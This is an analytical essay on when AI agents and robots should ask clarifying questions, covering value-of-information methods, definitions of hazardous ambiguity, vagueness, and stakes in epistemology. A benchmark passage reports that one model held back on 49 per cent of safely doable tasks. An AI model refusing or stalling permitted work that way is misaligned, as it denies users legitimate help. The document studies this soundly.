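In one pair of games, an agent that asked questions until it was 90 per cent confident took 17 to identify an alpaca. The value-of-information agent stopped after eight, when it was only 55 per cent confident but already right. In the diagnosis game, the agent using the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

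The averages show the same effect for Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the two models tested. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, it cut its questions about animals by half, from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, but asked almost as many about diseases (7.0, down from 7.6). The other model, GPT-4.1, barely changed its behaviour in either game.

Dong and colleagues also tested the agent on choosing flights and on shopping requests with details removed. Across all the tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning of its own. Its weak spot was expensive questions, as their results for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the paired games show:

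| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The scoring appears to add up ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect agent would earn 20 points before deductions for its questions. The gap of 1.36 points at a question penalty of 0.05 is the largest gain that Dong and colleagues report. But their detailed results for the same model, games and penalty give scores of 4.05 and 3.79, a gap of only 0.26 points.

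When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent did worse than the best alternative, which was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities would do at least as well as that on average, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. Unless the result was due to chance, the agent must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable in medical diagnosis than in the animal game, which is worrying because the stakes are higher in diagnosis.

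Unlike the surgeon's tray example, the games also treat all wrong guesses as equally bad. A correct diagnosis earns ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, but every wrong diagnosis earns nothing, whether the agent has missed appendicitis or a mild stomach upset. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) also uses fixed scores, in a game about identifying objects in a shop, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and asking a question loses 0.1. When all mistakes are penalized equally, the safest guess is the most likely one, so neither experiment can test whether an agent would choose a safe default.

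### When someone can correct the mistake

The calculations so far treat a wrong act as final. But if a robot brings the wrong cup, the user can usually send it back for the right one, and the robot learns much the same thing from the correction as it would have by asking.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in a method called REVOIR. The value of asking is the expected utility of acting on the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange. The value of acting is the expected utility of the action, plus what the agent expects to gain by trying again after a correction, minus a penalty for that correction. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value. A question therefore adds less when the penalty for corrections is smaller.

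Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. In one version the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked about two to six questions in the version without corrections, depending on how much reading and writing it assumed the user would tolerate. When the user could correct it, questions and corrections totaled two to four, and the answers were about as good. Every other method needed more clarification in total when corrections were possible.

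More reasoning did not substitute for this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini had more time to reason but only general instructions to reason before acting, it asked very few questions, and its gains in accuracy were limited and uneven.

REVOIR also did well on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone whose preferences the agent doesn't know. The user might want non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. These tasks didn't allow corrections, so they show that REVOIR chooses useful questions, not that it judges reversibility well. They also measured whether the agent met people's preferences, not whether it hurt anyone.

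Reversibility makes a large difference to the vial. Suppose a nurse reads the label before every injection and catches 99 wrong vials out of 100, at a cost of 2 each time. The average loss from passing the wrong vial falls from 1,000 to about 12:

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.98

With a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, the robot's expected regret is then about 1.2 instead of 100. Asking carries a penalty of 1, so it is only just worthwhile.

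But a correction helps only if someone notices the mistake before it does harm. REVOIR's simulated user rejects answers that miss the point, and human judges agreed with its decisions in 72 of 89 cases. People reading an answer to their own question are well placed to notice that it is wrong. A surgeon watching the patient, though, may take the wrong vial from the robot without noticing, and an injection can't be undone.

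### Where the losses come from

These calculations depend on the losses, which each system gets differently. The operator sets them in *CATWAY*, and Dong and colleagues chose the rewards in their games. REVOIR has a language model score each possible action against each thing the user might want. In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, which first appeared in 2000, Paek and Horvitz (2013) suggest asking users directly or running psychological experiments. They also describe a computer receptionist that can learn from its errors by lowering the value it places on guessing when users keep correcting its guesses. That works for a receptionist that books shuttle buses, but a surgical robot can't safely learn this way because its mistakes could be lethal.

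Rough figures are often good enough. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of picking the wrong vial and asking carries a penalty of 1, it should ask whenever the penalty for the wrong vial is more than 10, whether that penalty is 100 or 100,000. The exact number matters when the regret is close to the penalty for asking, but then guessing and asking are about equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

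A larger danger is that the executor doesn't know about the harm at all, which more precise arithmetic can't fix. A robot that thought both vials were harmless would assign the wrong one a loss of perhaps 2 and hand it over without asking.

### Rare readings and unimagined ones

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives unstable results. If a mistake would cause a loss of 10 million, a reading with a probability of one in a million adds 10 to the expected regret, which is enough to justify a question that causes a loss of 1. If the probability is one in a hundred million, the reading adds only 0.1, which is too little to justify it. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by intuition, so an executor could either keep asking about far-fetched readings or ignore a real danger.

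Current methods are too coarse to measure small risks. In the tests on factual questions, REVOIR considers five possible intentions. A language model scores each from 0 to 10, and the system turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are whole numbers, the smallest probability above zero is 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. But the robot in the vial example should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.1 per cent. If an intention's chance were just above that threshold, the system would have to assign it a probability of either zero or about 2.4 per cent or more.

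A reading that the executor has never thought of is worse, because the sum leaves it out. A robot that has seen only one vial gives probability 1 to the reading that refers to that vial, so it calculates an expected regret of zero even if it has overlooked another vial that makes the guess dangerous.

Even asking can leave an agent worse off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate a well-known proof that free information never lowers the expected reward of an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. But in *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis (2015) shows that information can have negative value when the agent is unaware of some possibilities, even if it has correct beliefs about everything it is aware of.

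Suppose a robot sees a clear vial of extract and a brown vial of anaesthetic, but misses a second brown vial, which contains an antiseptic. If it didn't ask a question, it would pass the extract as a safe default. Instead it asks, "The brown one?" The surgeon, who wants the antiseptic, says yes, and the robot hands over the anaesthetic. "Which vial do you want?" would have been a safer question because the surgeon could have named a vial that the robot hadn't noticed. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to questions with a fixed set of answers, which makes the value of each question easier to compute but also makes the agent less likely to discover that it has missed something.

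### Harms with no common scale

To compare a regret of 100 with an asking cost of 1, an executor has to measure a death and a moment's interruption in the same units. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing a long-winded answer, which wastes time, with breaking down the wrong door, which may be irreversible.

Health services make such comparisons. According to Jackson and colleagues, NICE, the UK body that assesses whether treatments are worth funding, values an extra year of life in good health at around £20,000 to £30,000. Suppose a wrong vial would shorten a patient's life by 40 such years, and a question takes up £10 of the operating team's time. At £25,000 a year, the lost years are worth £1 million, so the robot should ask whenever the chance of a fatal mistake is above one in 100,000.

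This calculation assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, for whom a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives is as bad as the certain loss of one. It also leaves out who is affected by the question and who by a mistake. The surgeon puts up with the question, but the patient would suffer from the mistake and has no say in how often the robot asks.

A hospital that rejected such conversions could instead forbid any guess that has more than a set chance of causing serious injury, and use expected regret only to choose among the remaining options. Even this limit implies a rough exchange rate between injuries and interruptions, because a stricter limit means more questions for each injury it prevents.

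## Which vagueness the definition leaves out, and which it should not

An instruction leaves open far too many details for an executor to work out the expected regret of each one. Someone who says "Clean the table" hasn't specified where to start, which cloth to use or how many times to wipe. Ding and colleagues want their definition to ignore this kind of openness, which they call "acceptable vagueness". Their prompt limits the term to vagueness without conflicting actions and gives "clean the table" as an example.

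They don't set out a procedure for finding such cases, but the definition suggests one:

1. List the plausible ways of carrying out the instruction in the scene.
2. Ask whether any of them would be unsafe or unacceptable.
3. If none would be, treat the openness as harmless and act.

"Clean the table" passes the filter if the table is bare and made of plastic. The robot can start at either end, use a sponge or a cloth, and wipe once or twice, and the table ends up clean. Only the thoroughness is strictly vague, since no exact number of crumbs separates a clean table from a dirty one. The instruction is merely general about where to start and what to wipe with. The filter treats all three choices alike because it is based on results.

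The robot can't start at both ends at once or pick up a cup at two speeds at once, but such actions conflict only if the difference affects the result.

The second step needs an amendment. Applied strictly, it would make even "clean the table" ambiguous, because somebody could use a wire brush and ruin the table. But a competent cleaner knows not to use a wire brush and doesn't have to ask. A bad way of carrying out an instruction should therefore count only if the executor can't recognise it and avoid it while still doing the job. This fits the word "compel" in the definition, since a cleaner doesn't have to guess about wire brushes. Whether an instruction is ambiguous can then depend on what the executor knows, as it did for the nurse and the robot at the surgeon's tray.

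### Why the words alone are not enough

A detector that used only the instruction's text would have to look for vague words, and almost every word is vague. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) illustrates this with the sorites paradox. Someone ten feet high is tall, and a person a thousandth of an inch shorter than a tall person is surely tall too. But 119,000 such steps lead to the absurd conclusion that a person one inch high is tall. The same reasoning works for "red", "child", "many" and "probably", and philosophers have constructed versions for "tadpole" and "chair". A detector of vague words would therefore flag "Bring me the chair" even in a room with one chair.

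Context often makes a vague word clear. Van Deemter (2009), in *What Game Theory can do for NLG*, a paper on how computers should choose their words, imagines sending someone to an airport to meet one of three people. "Tall" has borderline cases, but "the tall guy" picks out one person if he is the tallest of the three. The phrase may even be safer than a height in centimetres, because comparing people at a glance is easier than measuring them. "Pass me the tall vial" is also clear if one of the two vials on the tray is plainly taller.

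A text-only detector also has to give the same answer for "Pass me the vial" whether the tray holds one vial or two. Flagging the order prompts a pointless question when there is one vial, and not flagging it misses the danger when there are two. Adding detail wouldn't end the flagging either. If the robot asks how thoroughly to clean the table and the user replies, "Until the crumbs are gone," the detector can then flag "crumbs" as vague.

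Needless questions take up the user's time and attention. Suppose a household robot receives 30 instructions a day and asks about three open details in each. If every exchange takes ten seconds, the user spends 15 minutes a day answering. The user may also stop paying attention and answer a question about medicine as carelessly as the 89 questions about cloths and crumbs.

Van Deemter illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers with a computer that advises the crews who salt icy Scottish roads. It can report either that roads in the Highlands are icy or that roads above 500 metres are. With the Highlands message, the crews treat 10 roads needlessly and miss 10 dangerous ones. With the more cautious 500-metre message, they treat 100 needlessly but miss only 2. If the penalty is 0.1 for each needless treatment and 0.5 for each missed road, the totals are 6 and 11, so the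 Highlands message is better. If the penalty for a missed road were 2, the totals would be 21 and 14, and the more cautious message would be better. Van Deemter admits that such penalties are hard to justify. But a detector that flagged every vague word would raise more false alarms than either message, much as salting every road would.

### What vague words are good for

Vagueness in an instruction can be useful as well as tolerable. Parikh (1994), in *Vagueness and utility*, considers how a word can help two people who disagree about where it applies. In the example, which van Deemter retells in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, Ann asks Bob to find her topology book and adds that it is blue.

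Suppose Ann has 400 books. She would call 100 of them blue, Bob would call 80 blue, and they agree on 70. Without a description, Bob would have to look through about 200 books on average. With one, he starts with the 80 that he considers blue. There is a 70 per cent chance that Ann's book is among them, in which case he finds it after about 40. Otherwise he searches all 80 in vain and then about half of the other 320, which makes 240. His average search is:

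0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 240 = 100

The word "blue" halves Bob's search even though he and Ann disagree about 40 of the books. If the book is not among those Bob calls blue, the word leaves him worse off than no description would. But it helps on average as long as the chance that the book is among those he calls blue is greater than 20 per cent, the share of all the books that he calls blue.

So far, Ann and Bob each draw a sharp line between blue and not blue, but in different places. Van Deemter argues that Bob would do better to treat "blue" as vague. Suppose he regards another 60 books as borderline, including all 30 that only Ann calls blue. If he searches the borderline books second, the unlucky search takes about 110 books instead of 240, and the average falls from 100 to 61.

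Ann's loose use of "blue" is harmless because Bob can read the titles and will know when he has found the right book. A nurse fetching "the blue vial" from a shelf of unlabelled vials has no such check. If the nurse and the surgeon disagree about whether a greenish vial is blue, the patient could get the wrong drug.

The example shows that an imprecise word can be better than no word, but not that it can be better than a precise one. Lipman argues that vagueness has no such advantage in standard game theory when speaker and hearer want the same thing. The speaker sees something, such as a person's height, and sends a message that the hearer acts on. If the speaker is inconsistent about whom to call "tall", the expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from several consistent rules, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. In Lipman's airport example, there are three people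 and only two words. The best rule uses one word for heights above the median and the other for heights below it, with no borderline cases. The hearer then tries the tallest or the shortest person and is right about 58 per cent of the time.

A message can also be brief without being vague. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, describe a language with only two messages, "taller than 185cm" and "shorter than 185cm". These messages leave out most detail about height, but the boundary between them is exact. Experiments point in the same direction. *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness* reviews earlier tests with human participants, adds new ones on descriptions of objects, and concludes that the benefits of vague terms come from other features that tend to accompany vagueness.

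These findings don't weaken the case for the filter. *Utility and Language Generation* (2009) separates why languages contain vague expressions from when a speaker should choose one. Someone who wants a clean table faces only the second question, and can't first get everyone to agree on how many crumbs a clean table may have. A robot that demanded every detail would take away the benefit of a vague instruction, whether that benefit comes from vagueness or from brevity.

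Lipman doesn't think vagueness is useless either, and concludes that the models are missing something. One possibility is that vagueness helps because people can't foresee every situation. Contracts often require "taking appropriate care" because the parties know that something they haven't imagined may happen. Lipman adds that nobody yet has a plausible model of this, but the idea applies to instructions too. A user who says "Clean the table carefully" doesn't have to anticipate a full glass of wine near the edge. An executor given an exact path for the cloth might hit the glass by following it.

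### Five hard cases

Suppose a surgeon tells a robot to "press gently" on bleeding tissue. Like "Warm the flask", the order seems to meet the uniqueness criterion, and none of the four types of ambiguity covers an adverb like "gently". Ding and colleagues' prompt could lead a model to accept the order as vagueness without conflicting actions. But if the bleeding stops at 2 newtons and the tissue tears at 5, a robot that takes "gently" to mean 6 will injure the patient, so the order is ambiguous for a robot that doesn't know the safe range. Asking the surgeon may not be the best remedy, since the reply might only be "Quite gently." A robot with a force sensor could press lightly and increase the force until the bleeding stopped. It would have to guess only if the bleeding continued.

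"Put the coffee in a mug" is unambiguous in a kitchen with two clean mugs, because "a mug" leaves the choice to the robot and either one will do. If one is cracked, the robot can use the other without asking. But one mug may be a colleague's favourite, and the user may be annoyed to get it. AmbiK, a collection of ambiguous kitchen instructions, puts such preferences in a separate category. They are a reason to ask when asking is easy, but they don't mean the robot can't complete the task safely.

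"Clean the desk" is harder to interpret when loose papers cover the desk. It could mean wiping the surface or getting rid of the papers, which might include somebody's only copy of something. The robot can avoid that loss by stacking the papers, wiping the desk and putting them back, but that doesn't complete the task if the user wanted the papers gone. The robot has to ask to be sure of both avoiding the loss and completing the task, so the instruction is ambiguous. "Clean the table" uses the same verb, so the conflicting treatment of "clean" in Ding and colleagues' prompts can't be settled without knowing what is on the furniture.

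An order can also be clear but dangerous, like the earlier one to switch on a soldering iron, and the definition doesn't count such orders as ambiguous. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots' safety decisions, distinguishes harmful aims, which a robot should refuse, from acceptable tasks that need safeguards. "Pass me the knife" needs a safeguard if the blade would point at the person receiving it, but the robot can turn the knife round without asking anything.

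Finally, an instruction can be dangerous because of a hazard that nobody present knows about. Suppose the tray holds a single vial labelled as herbal extract, but the pharmacy filled it with anaesthetic by mistake. "Pass me the vial" is then dangerous but not ambiguous. The robot knows what the surgeon meant but not what the vial contains, and the surgeon couldn't tell it if asked. Testing the contents or improving the pharmacy's checks would help, but the surgeon had no reason to word the order differently.

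### Unclear instructions and dangerous ones

Whether an instruction is unclear and whether it is dangerous are separate matters, so there are four combinations:

| | Safe to follow | Dangerous to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Clean the table", when the table is bare: do it | "Turn on the switch", when it powers a soldering iron on a wooden desk: warn the user or refuse |
| Unclear | "Bring me the cup", when there are two identical clean cups: bring either | "Pass me the vial", when one of two vials could kill the patient: ask which |

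The hazardous-guesswork definition is meant to flag only the order for the vial, while a detector of physical danger would also flag the soldering iron.

Cui and colleagues tested separately how well models handle unclear instructions and dangerous ones. In one part of their benchmark, a model sees a single image and an instruction, and must choose whether to proceed, ask for missing information, add safeguards or refuse. It must also identify any risk and propose a suitable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 got all of this right for 82 per cent of the harmful requests, but only 48 per cent of the requests that lacked information. A model can therefore be good at spotting harmful aims but poor at handling unclear instructions.

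The same model held back on 49 per cent of the tasks that it could safely have carried out as they stood. Doubtful labels probably explain little of this, because when three experts reviewed 50 of the safe tasks, they accepted more than one response for only 4 per cent. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, held back on only 2 per cent of the safe tasks, but this doesn't show good judgement, because it also went ahead with 65 per cent of the tasks that called for a question, a safeguard or a refusal.

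### Two readings of "safe completion"

The verdicts on the mug and the desk depend on what "safe completion" means. If it means completing a task that fits the instruction's wording without causing physical harm, the mug poses no difficulty, but neither do many of the instructions that Ding and colleagues call ambiguous. Nobody gets hurt if a robot brings the wrong "nice book", moves the wrong "comfortable couch", or throws away all the papers on a desk. If damage to property also counted as harm, throwing away the papers would be unsafe, but bringing the wrong book or moving the wrong couch would still count as safe.

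"Safe completion" could instead mean safely doing what the speaker wanted. The instructions about the book and the couch would then be ambiguous again, as would the one about the mug if the user has a favourite. But "clean the table" would also become ambiguous, because a user expecting guests may want the table polished, while one about to do some gardening on it may want only the crumbs gone. The filter would then remove little except details the speaker doesn't care about, such as which end to start from.

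A compromise is to require a result that the speaker would accept, even if they would have preferred another. Most people would drink their coffee from the second-best mug, but would want the robot to put the couch back. This comes closest to Ding and colleagues' examples, since it usually excludes the table example and includes the couch example. But people tolerate different things, so an annotator who has never met the speaker has to judge what an ordinary person would accept, and may be wrong about this speaker.

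The compromise also stretches the word "hazardous", because having to move a couch back is a nuisance, not a danger. If "hazardous" covers only injury and damage, the robot needs another reason to ask about the couch. Expected regret provides one, as it did for the choice between tea and coffee.

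## Whether the stakes should decide if an instruction is ambiguous

In each of two operating rooms, a surgeon says "Pass me the vial" to a robot that sees two vials with labels it can't read. In the first room, one vial holds a herbal extract and the other a lethal anaesthetic. In the second, the vials are identical and both hold saline. Although the words and the number of vials that fit them are the same in both rooms, the hazardous-guesswork definition counts the order as ambiguous only in the first, because no choice between the saline vials can hurt anyone.

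These two cases differ in the surgeon's preference as well as in the stakes. A surgeon who wants saline doesn't care which of two identical vials arrives, and may have no particular one in mind. A third tray, with a 10 ml and a 20 ml vial of saline, removes the difference in preference. The surgeon wants the larger vial, the robot doesn't know this, and passing the smaller one wastes a few seconds. The definition still classifies the order as unambiguous because a short delay isn't a hazard, although the order now differs from the one over the anaesthetic only in its stakes.

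### Renaming risk as ambiguity

A robot should obviously take more care over the anaesthetic. What critics can object to is calling the extra danger ambiguity:

1. Two vials fit the surgeon's words, whether the tray holds the extract and the anaesthetic or the two sizes of saline.
2. The robot has equally little evidence in each case about which vial the surgeon means.
3. How ambiguous an instruction is depends only on which interpretations the words and the evidence leave open.
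4. The order is therefore equally ambiguous over both trays.
5. The hazardous-guesswork definition classifies the two orders differently, so it measures something other than ambiguity.

A defender has to reject the third premise. Ding and colleagues introduce their definition to concentrate on critical failures between people and robots. Like an airline's definition of "oversized baggage", a definition made for a purpose can be useful or misleading, but it can't be false.

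Defining ambiguity by risk misleads people who still use the word in its ordinary sense. A surgeon's order might leave a robot unsure which vial to hand over, when the wrong one would be dangerous. If a nurse then brings in a drug that reverses the anaesthetic within seconds, a mistake becomes only a nuisance. The order now counts as unambiguous, although the robot knows no more about what the surgeon wants. An engineer told that the ambiguity was gone would wrongly assume that the wording or the robot's understanding had changed.

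The third premise has a weak point, because nobody can count interpretations without deciding which differences matter. Otherwise, every possible speed of the robot's arm would count as a separate interpretation. Any workable notion of ambiguity therefore has to take into account what people want from the result.

But this shows only that a difference has to matter, and a difference can matter without being dangerous. Two interpretations could count as distinct whenever the best action under one is not the best under the other, whether a mistake wastes five seconds or ends a life. By that test, the surgeon's order is unclear in the cases of the anaesthetic and the two sizes of saline, but clear in the case of the identical vials.

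### Knowing the danger in advance

Since the robot can't read the labels, it can't tell the anaesthetic tray from the one with identical vials of saline. That is awkward for a definition that should help it decide when to stop:

1. To find out whether an instruction is ambiguous, an executor has to find out whether a wrong guess would be hazardous.
2. An executor that is unaware of a danger can't do this.
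3. Executors that are unaware of a danger are the ones that most need a warning.
4. The definition therefore gives no warning where one is most necessary.

One reply is that a definition of ambiguity doesn't have to include a way to detect it. This answers the objection for a researcher who knows what is in the vials and wants to label the scene correctly, but it doesn't help the robot, which doesn't know what is in them.

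Another reply is to judge the hazard by what the robot knows. Suppose one such tray in 100 holds the lethal anaesthetic. Under the losses used earlier, picking a vial at random from that tray has an expected regret of 255. A robot that can't tell the trays apart then has an expected regret of at least 2.55 (0.01 × 255). This is more than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the robot should ask, even though 99 trays in 100 are harmless.

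The two replies conflict. If ambiguity depends on the trays' actual contents, the definition distinguishes the two trays but the robot can't apply it. The robot can apply a definition based on its own evidence, but must then give the same verdict on trays that look the same. Ding and colleagues aim to detect "objective" ambiguity, which favours using the contents, but they also describe an agent having to guess, which favours using the evidence.

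A robot that assesses uncertainty and danger separately avoids this difficulty. It can detect that two vials fit the order without knowing any pharmacology. Not knowing what they contain is then a further reason for caution.

### Clearer words or a safer tray

Either clearer words, such as "the vial on the left", or a safer tray would make the order unambiguous under the definition. The label "ambiguous" doesn't show which remedy would be better.

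Defining ambiguity by risk can mislead people who use the label to track progress. Suppose a hospital's robots report 40 ambiguous orders a month, and the number falls to 5 after the hospital locks up its most dangerous drugs. The surgeons speak no more precisely than before, but a manager might conclude that they do and cancel their training. The number will rise again when another dangerous drug arrives in a similar vial. The manager could have seen what had changed from separate counts of unclear orders and dangerous trays.

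A defender can reply that an alarm doesn't have to provide a diagnosis, since a smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't show what is burning. Besides labelling the instruction, the system that Ding and colleagues built names the types of ambiguity, gives a short explanation and can suggest a question for the user. However, the types describe only what is unclear in the instruction, and there is no separate entry for how bad a mistake would be. The question can lead to a clearer instruction, but it won't prompt anyone to remove a hazard, for example by moving the anaesthetic.

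### Combining the two only in the decision to act

The alternative is to record uncertainty and stakes separately, and to combine them only when the executor decides what to do, as Dong and colleagues do with ambiguity, risk and the user's effort. For the three trays, this gives:

| Contents of the tray | Is it unclear which vial to pass? | Result of a wrong choice | Hazardous-guesswork definition | What the robot should do |
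|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and anaesthetic | Yes | The patient could die | Ambiguous | Ask |
| 10 ml and 20 ml of saline | Yes | A few seconds lost | Unambiguous | Ask only if that is quicker than swapping the vials |
| Two identical vials of saline | No, either will do | None | Unambiguous | Pass either |

The definition gives the last two trays the same label, even though the robot has reason to wonder about only one of them.

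Whether to ask also depends on things unrelated to the instruction. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks and share one person's attention. An agent that searches for a missing detail instead of asking leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can continue any independent work while it waits for an answer. If stakes belonged in the definition just because they affect whether to ask, the person's other work would belong there too, and "Pass me the vial" would become less ambiguous as the surgeon got busier.

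According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a multi-agent system that separates detecting underspecified instructions from executing code.

Ambiguity and stakes can't be completely separated, because danger is sometimes evidence about what the speaker meant. A surgeon who knew that a lethal vial was on the tray would probably not call it just "the vial", so the casual wording makes it more likely that the surgeon means the extract. The robot therefore has to consider the danger when it estimates how likely each interpretation is, as well as how harmful a mistake would be.

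A single label is still simpler for annotators to apply, and it may be enough for a robot that can only stop and ask. The case for it is weaker when the robot can also look again, choose a safe default or wait.

### Do the stakes affect what someone knows?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about knowledge. Stanley (2005) argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for them. Two people with the same evidence could therefore differ in what they know.

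In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) defend a related view with two cases about a train from Boston. In the first, you are going on holiday and would mildly prefer an express. A stranger tells you that the train makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. Intuitively, you know that it stops there. In the second, your career depends on getting to Foxboro, and you overhear the same remark. Intuitively, you don't know that the train stops there, and you should check.

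Fantl and McGrath admit that these intuitions can't settle the matter, so they add an argument. Let p be the claim that the train stops in Foxboro:

1. You know p.
2. You know that if p is true, boarding now is the best thing you can do.
3. You therefore know that boarding now is the best thing you can do.
4. It is therefore rational for you to board now.

When your career is at stake, it isn't rational to board without checking, even though doing so would be best if the train does stop. The conclusion is false and the second premise is true, so you don't know p. Fantl and McGrath also defend a more general condition, that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to prefer as if it were true.

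This argument gives Ding and colleagues some support that they don't claim. Suppose an instruction is unclear to an executor whenever the executor doesn't know what the speaker means. If knowledge depends on stakes, clarity does too. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the surgeon wants the vial on the left. If the penalty for passing the wrong size of saline is 2, the robot's expected regret is 0.1, so it can act as if it knew. If the penalty for passing the wrong drug is 1,000, its expected regret is 50, so it can't. The instruction would then be clear for the saline but unclear for the anaesthetic.

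The argument no longer supports the definition when the robot has no idea which vial the surgeon means. If the robot knew that the surgeon wanted the left vial, it should prefer to pass that one, but at even odds it has no reason to prefer either. It therefore fails Fantl and McGrath's condition for knowledge when the choice is between two sizes of saline, just as it does when the choice involves the anaesthetic. The argument can explain why danger makes a fairly clear order unclear, but it gives no reason to call an unclear order clear when a wrong guess would be harmless.

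Opponents say that stakes affect only what people should do or say. Richard Foley, as Fantl and McGrath report, distinguishes rational belief from responsible belief and holds that only the standards for responsible belief rise with the importance of the issue. Keith Lehrer suggests that when a lot depends on p, it may be inappropriate even for someone who knows that p to say "I know that p." Both sides can accept that high stakes aren't normally evidence for or against p. Similarly, on the separated view, the anaesthetic could change what the robot should do without changing how clear the order is.

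Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, says that the defence of views like Stanley's depends centrally on the idea that knowledge is the standard for reasoning about what to do. Opponents can therefore resist such views by challenging that idea.

In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) discusses what Stanley calls "Ignorant High Stakes" cases, which parallel the robot that can't read the labels. He argues that being ignorant or wrong about the odds of a bet can remove a person's knowledge without changing what they believe or whether the belief is justified. By analogy, the anaesthetic could make an order ambiguous for a robot that has no sign of it. The definition would then be coherent, but the robot still couldn't use it as a warning.

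Even supporters disagree about which practical facts matter. Weatherson (2024) holds that long odds, rather than high stakes, take knowledge away. A robot that risks a penalty of 1,000 to avoid a question with a penalty of 1 faces long odds. If the patient is bleeding and the question has a penalty of 200, the odds are only five to one, though the wrong vial is just as deadly. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, complains that philosophers have hardly analysed stakes and distinguishes three kinds, concerning events, knowledge and actions. In the train case, the person who might be wrong is also the one who would suffer, but a robot that passes the wrong vial loses nothing, so a definition for robots has to count the patient's stakes as well.

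Fantl and McGrath later distinguished the claim that knowledge depends on stakes from the one they had defended in 2002. Their own claim is that if you know something, being less than certain of it makes no difference to what you should do. By analogy, an instruction would be clear enough if the remaining doubt about its meaning made no difference to what the executor should do. This standard ties clarity to action without requiring danger. It covers only whether an instruction is clear enough to act on, so how clear it is can be measured separately.

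### Verdicts and probabilities

An older dispute in the philosophy of science is closer to the engineering problem, because it concerns what one expert should report to another. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid judging how serious a mistake would be. Their job is to accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. They should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

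Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, reverses this argument. The evidence for the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. The scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which of them will use the vaccine, and adopting the doctor's standard for everyone would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should supply a probability and let each of them weigh the consequences.

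An ambiguity detector is in much the same position as the scientist. The tray with the extract and the anaesthetic might be next to a patient or next to a plastic dummy that students practise on. A detector that examines only the tray and the instruction can report that two vials fit and that each is about equally likely, but no single judgement it makes about the hazard would be right in both cases. Adding the patient or the dummy to the scene would help, but the detector would then have to model everything that might happen to the vial after the robot lets go of it.

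Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He argues that reporting that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and that this also requires a judgement about mistakes. Jeffrey replies that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, but concedes that his view faces great difficulties. For example, it needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

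Part of Rudner's point applies to robots. A detector has to stop looking eventually, and how thoroughly it should search for another vial depends on what it might miss. Similarly, an estimate precise enough for cups may be too coarse for lethal drugs. So stakes can properly influence how much effort goes into measuring uncertainty, even if they aren't part of what the detector measures.

Whether the stakes should count also depends on the form of the detector's output. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by reconsidering the form in which they must communicate their results. Ding and colleagues ask their detector for one of two labels, so someone has to decide how much doubt is enough for "ambiguous", and the seriousness of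 a mistake is a sensible basis for that decision. If the detector could instead report the possible targets and their probabilities, the decision could be left to whoever knows what the vial is for.

### What people say they would do

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran two experiments on how uncertainty and costs affect whether people act or ask. In the first, 125 native English speakers chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Customers either almost certainly wanted one kind of drink, such as soft drinks, or were equally likely to want either of two kinds. The bar had two or four drinks of each kind, so a complete answer was short or long. Participants could list everything, list only one kind or ask what the customer wanted.

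With a long list, they asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With a short list, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and they were more likely to list everything instead. The stakes in this experiment were the effort of giving a long answer and involved no danger.

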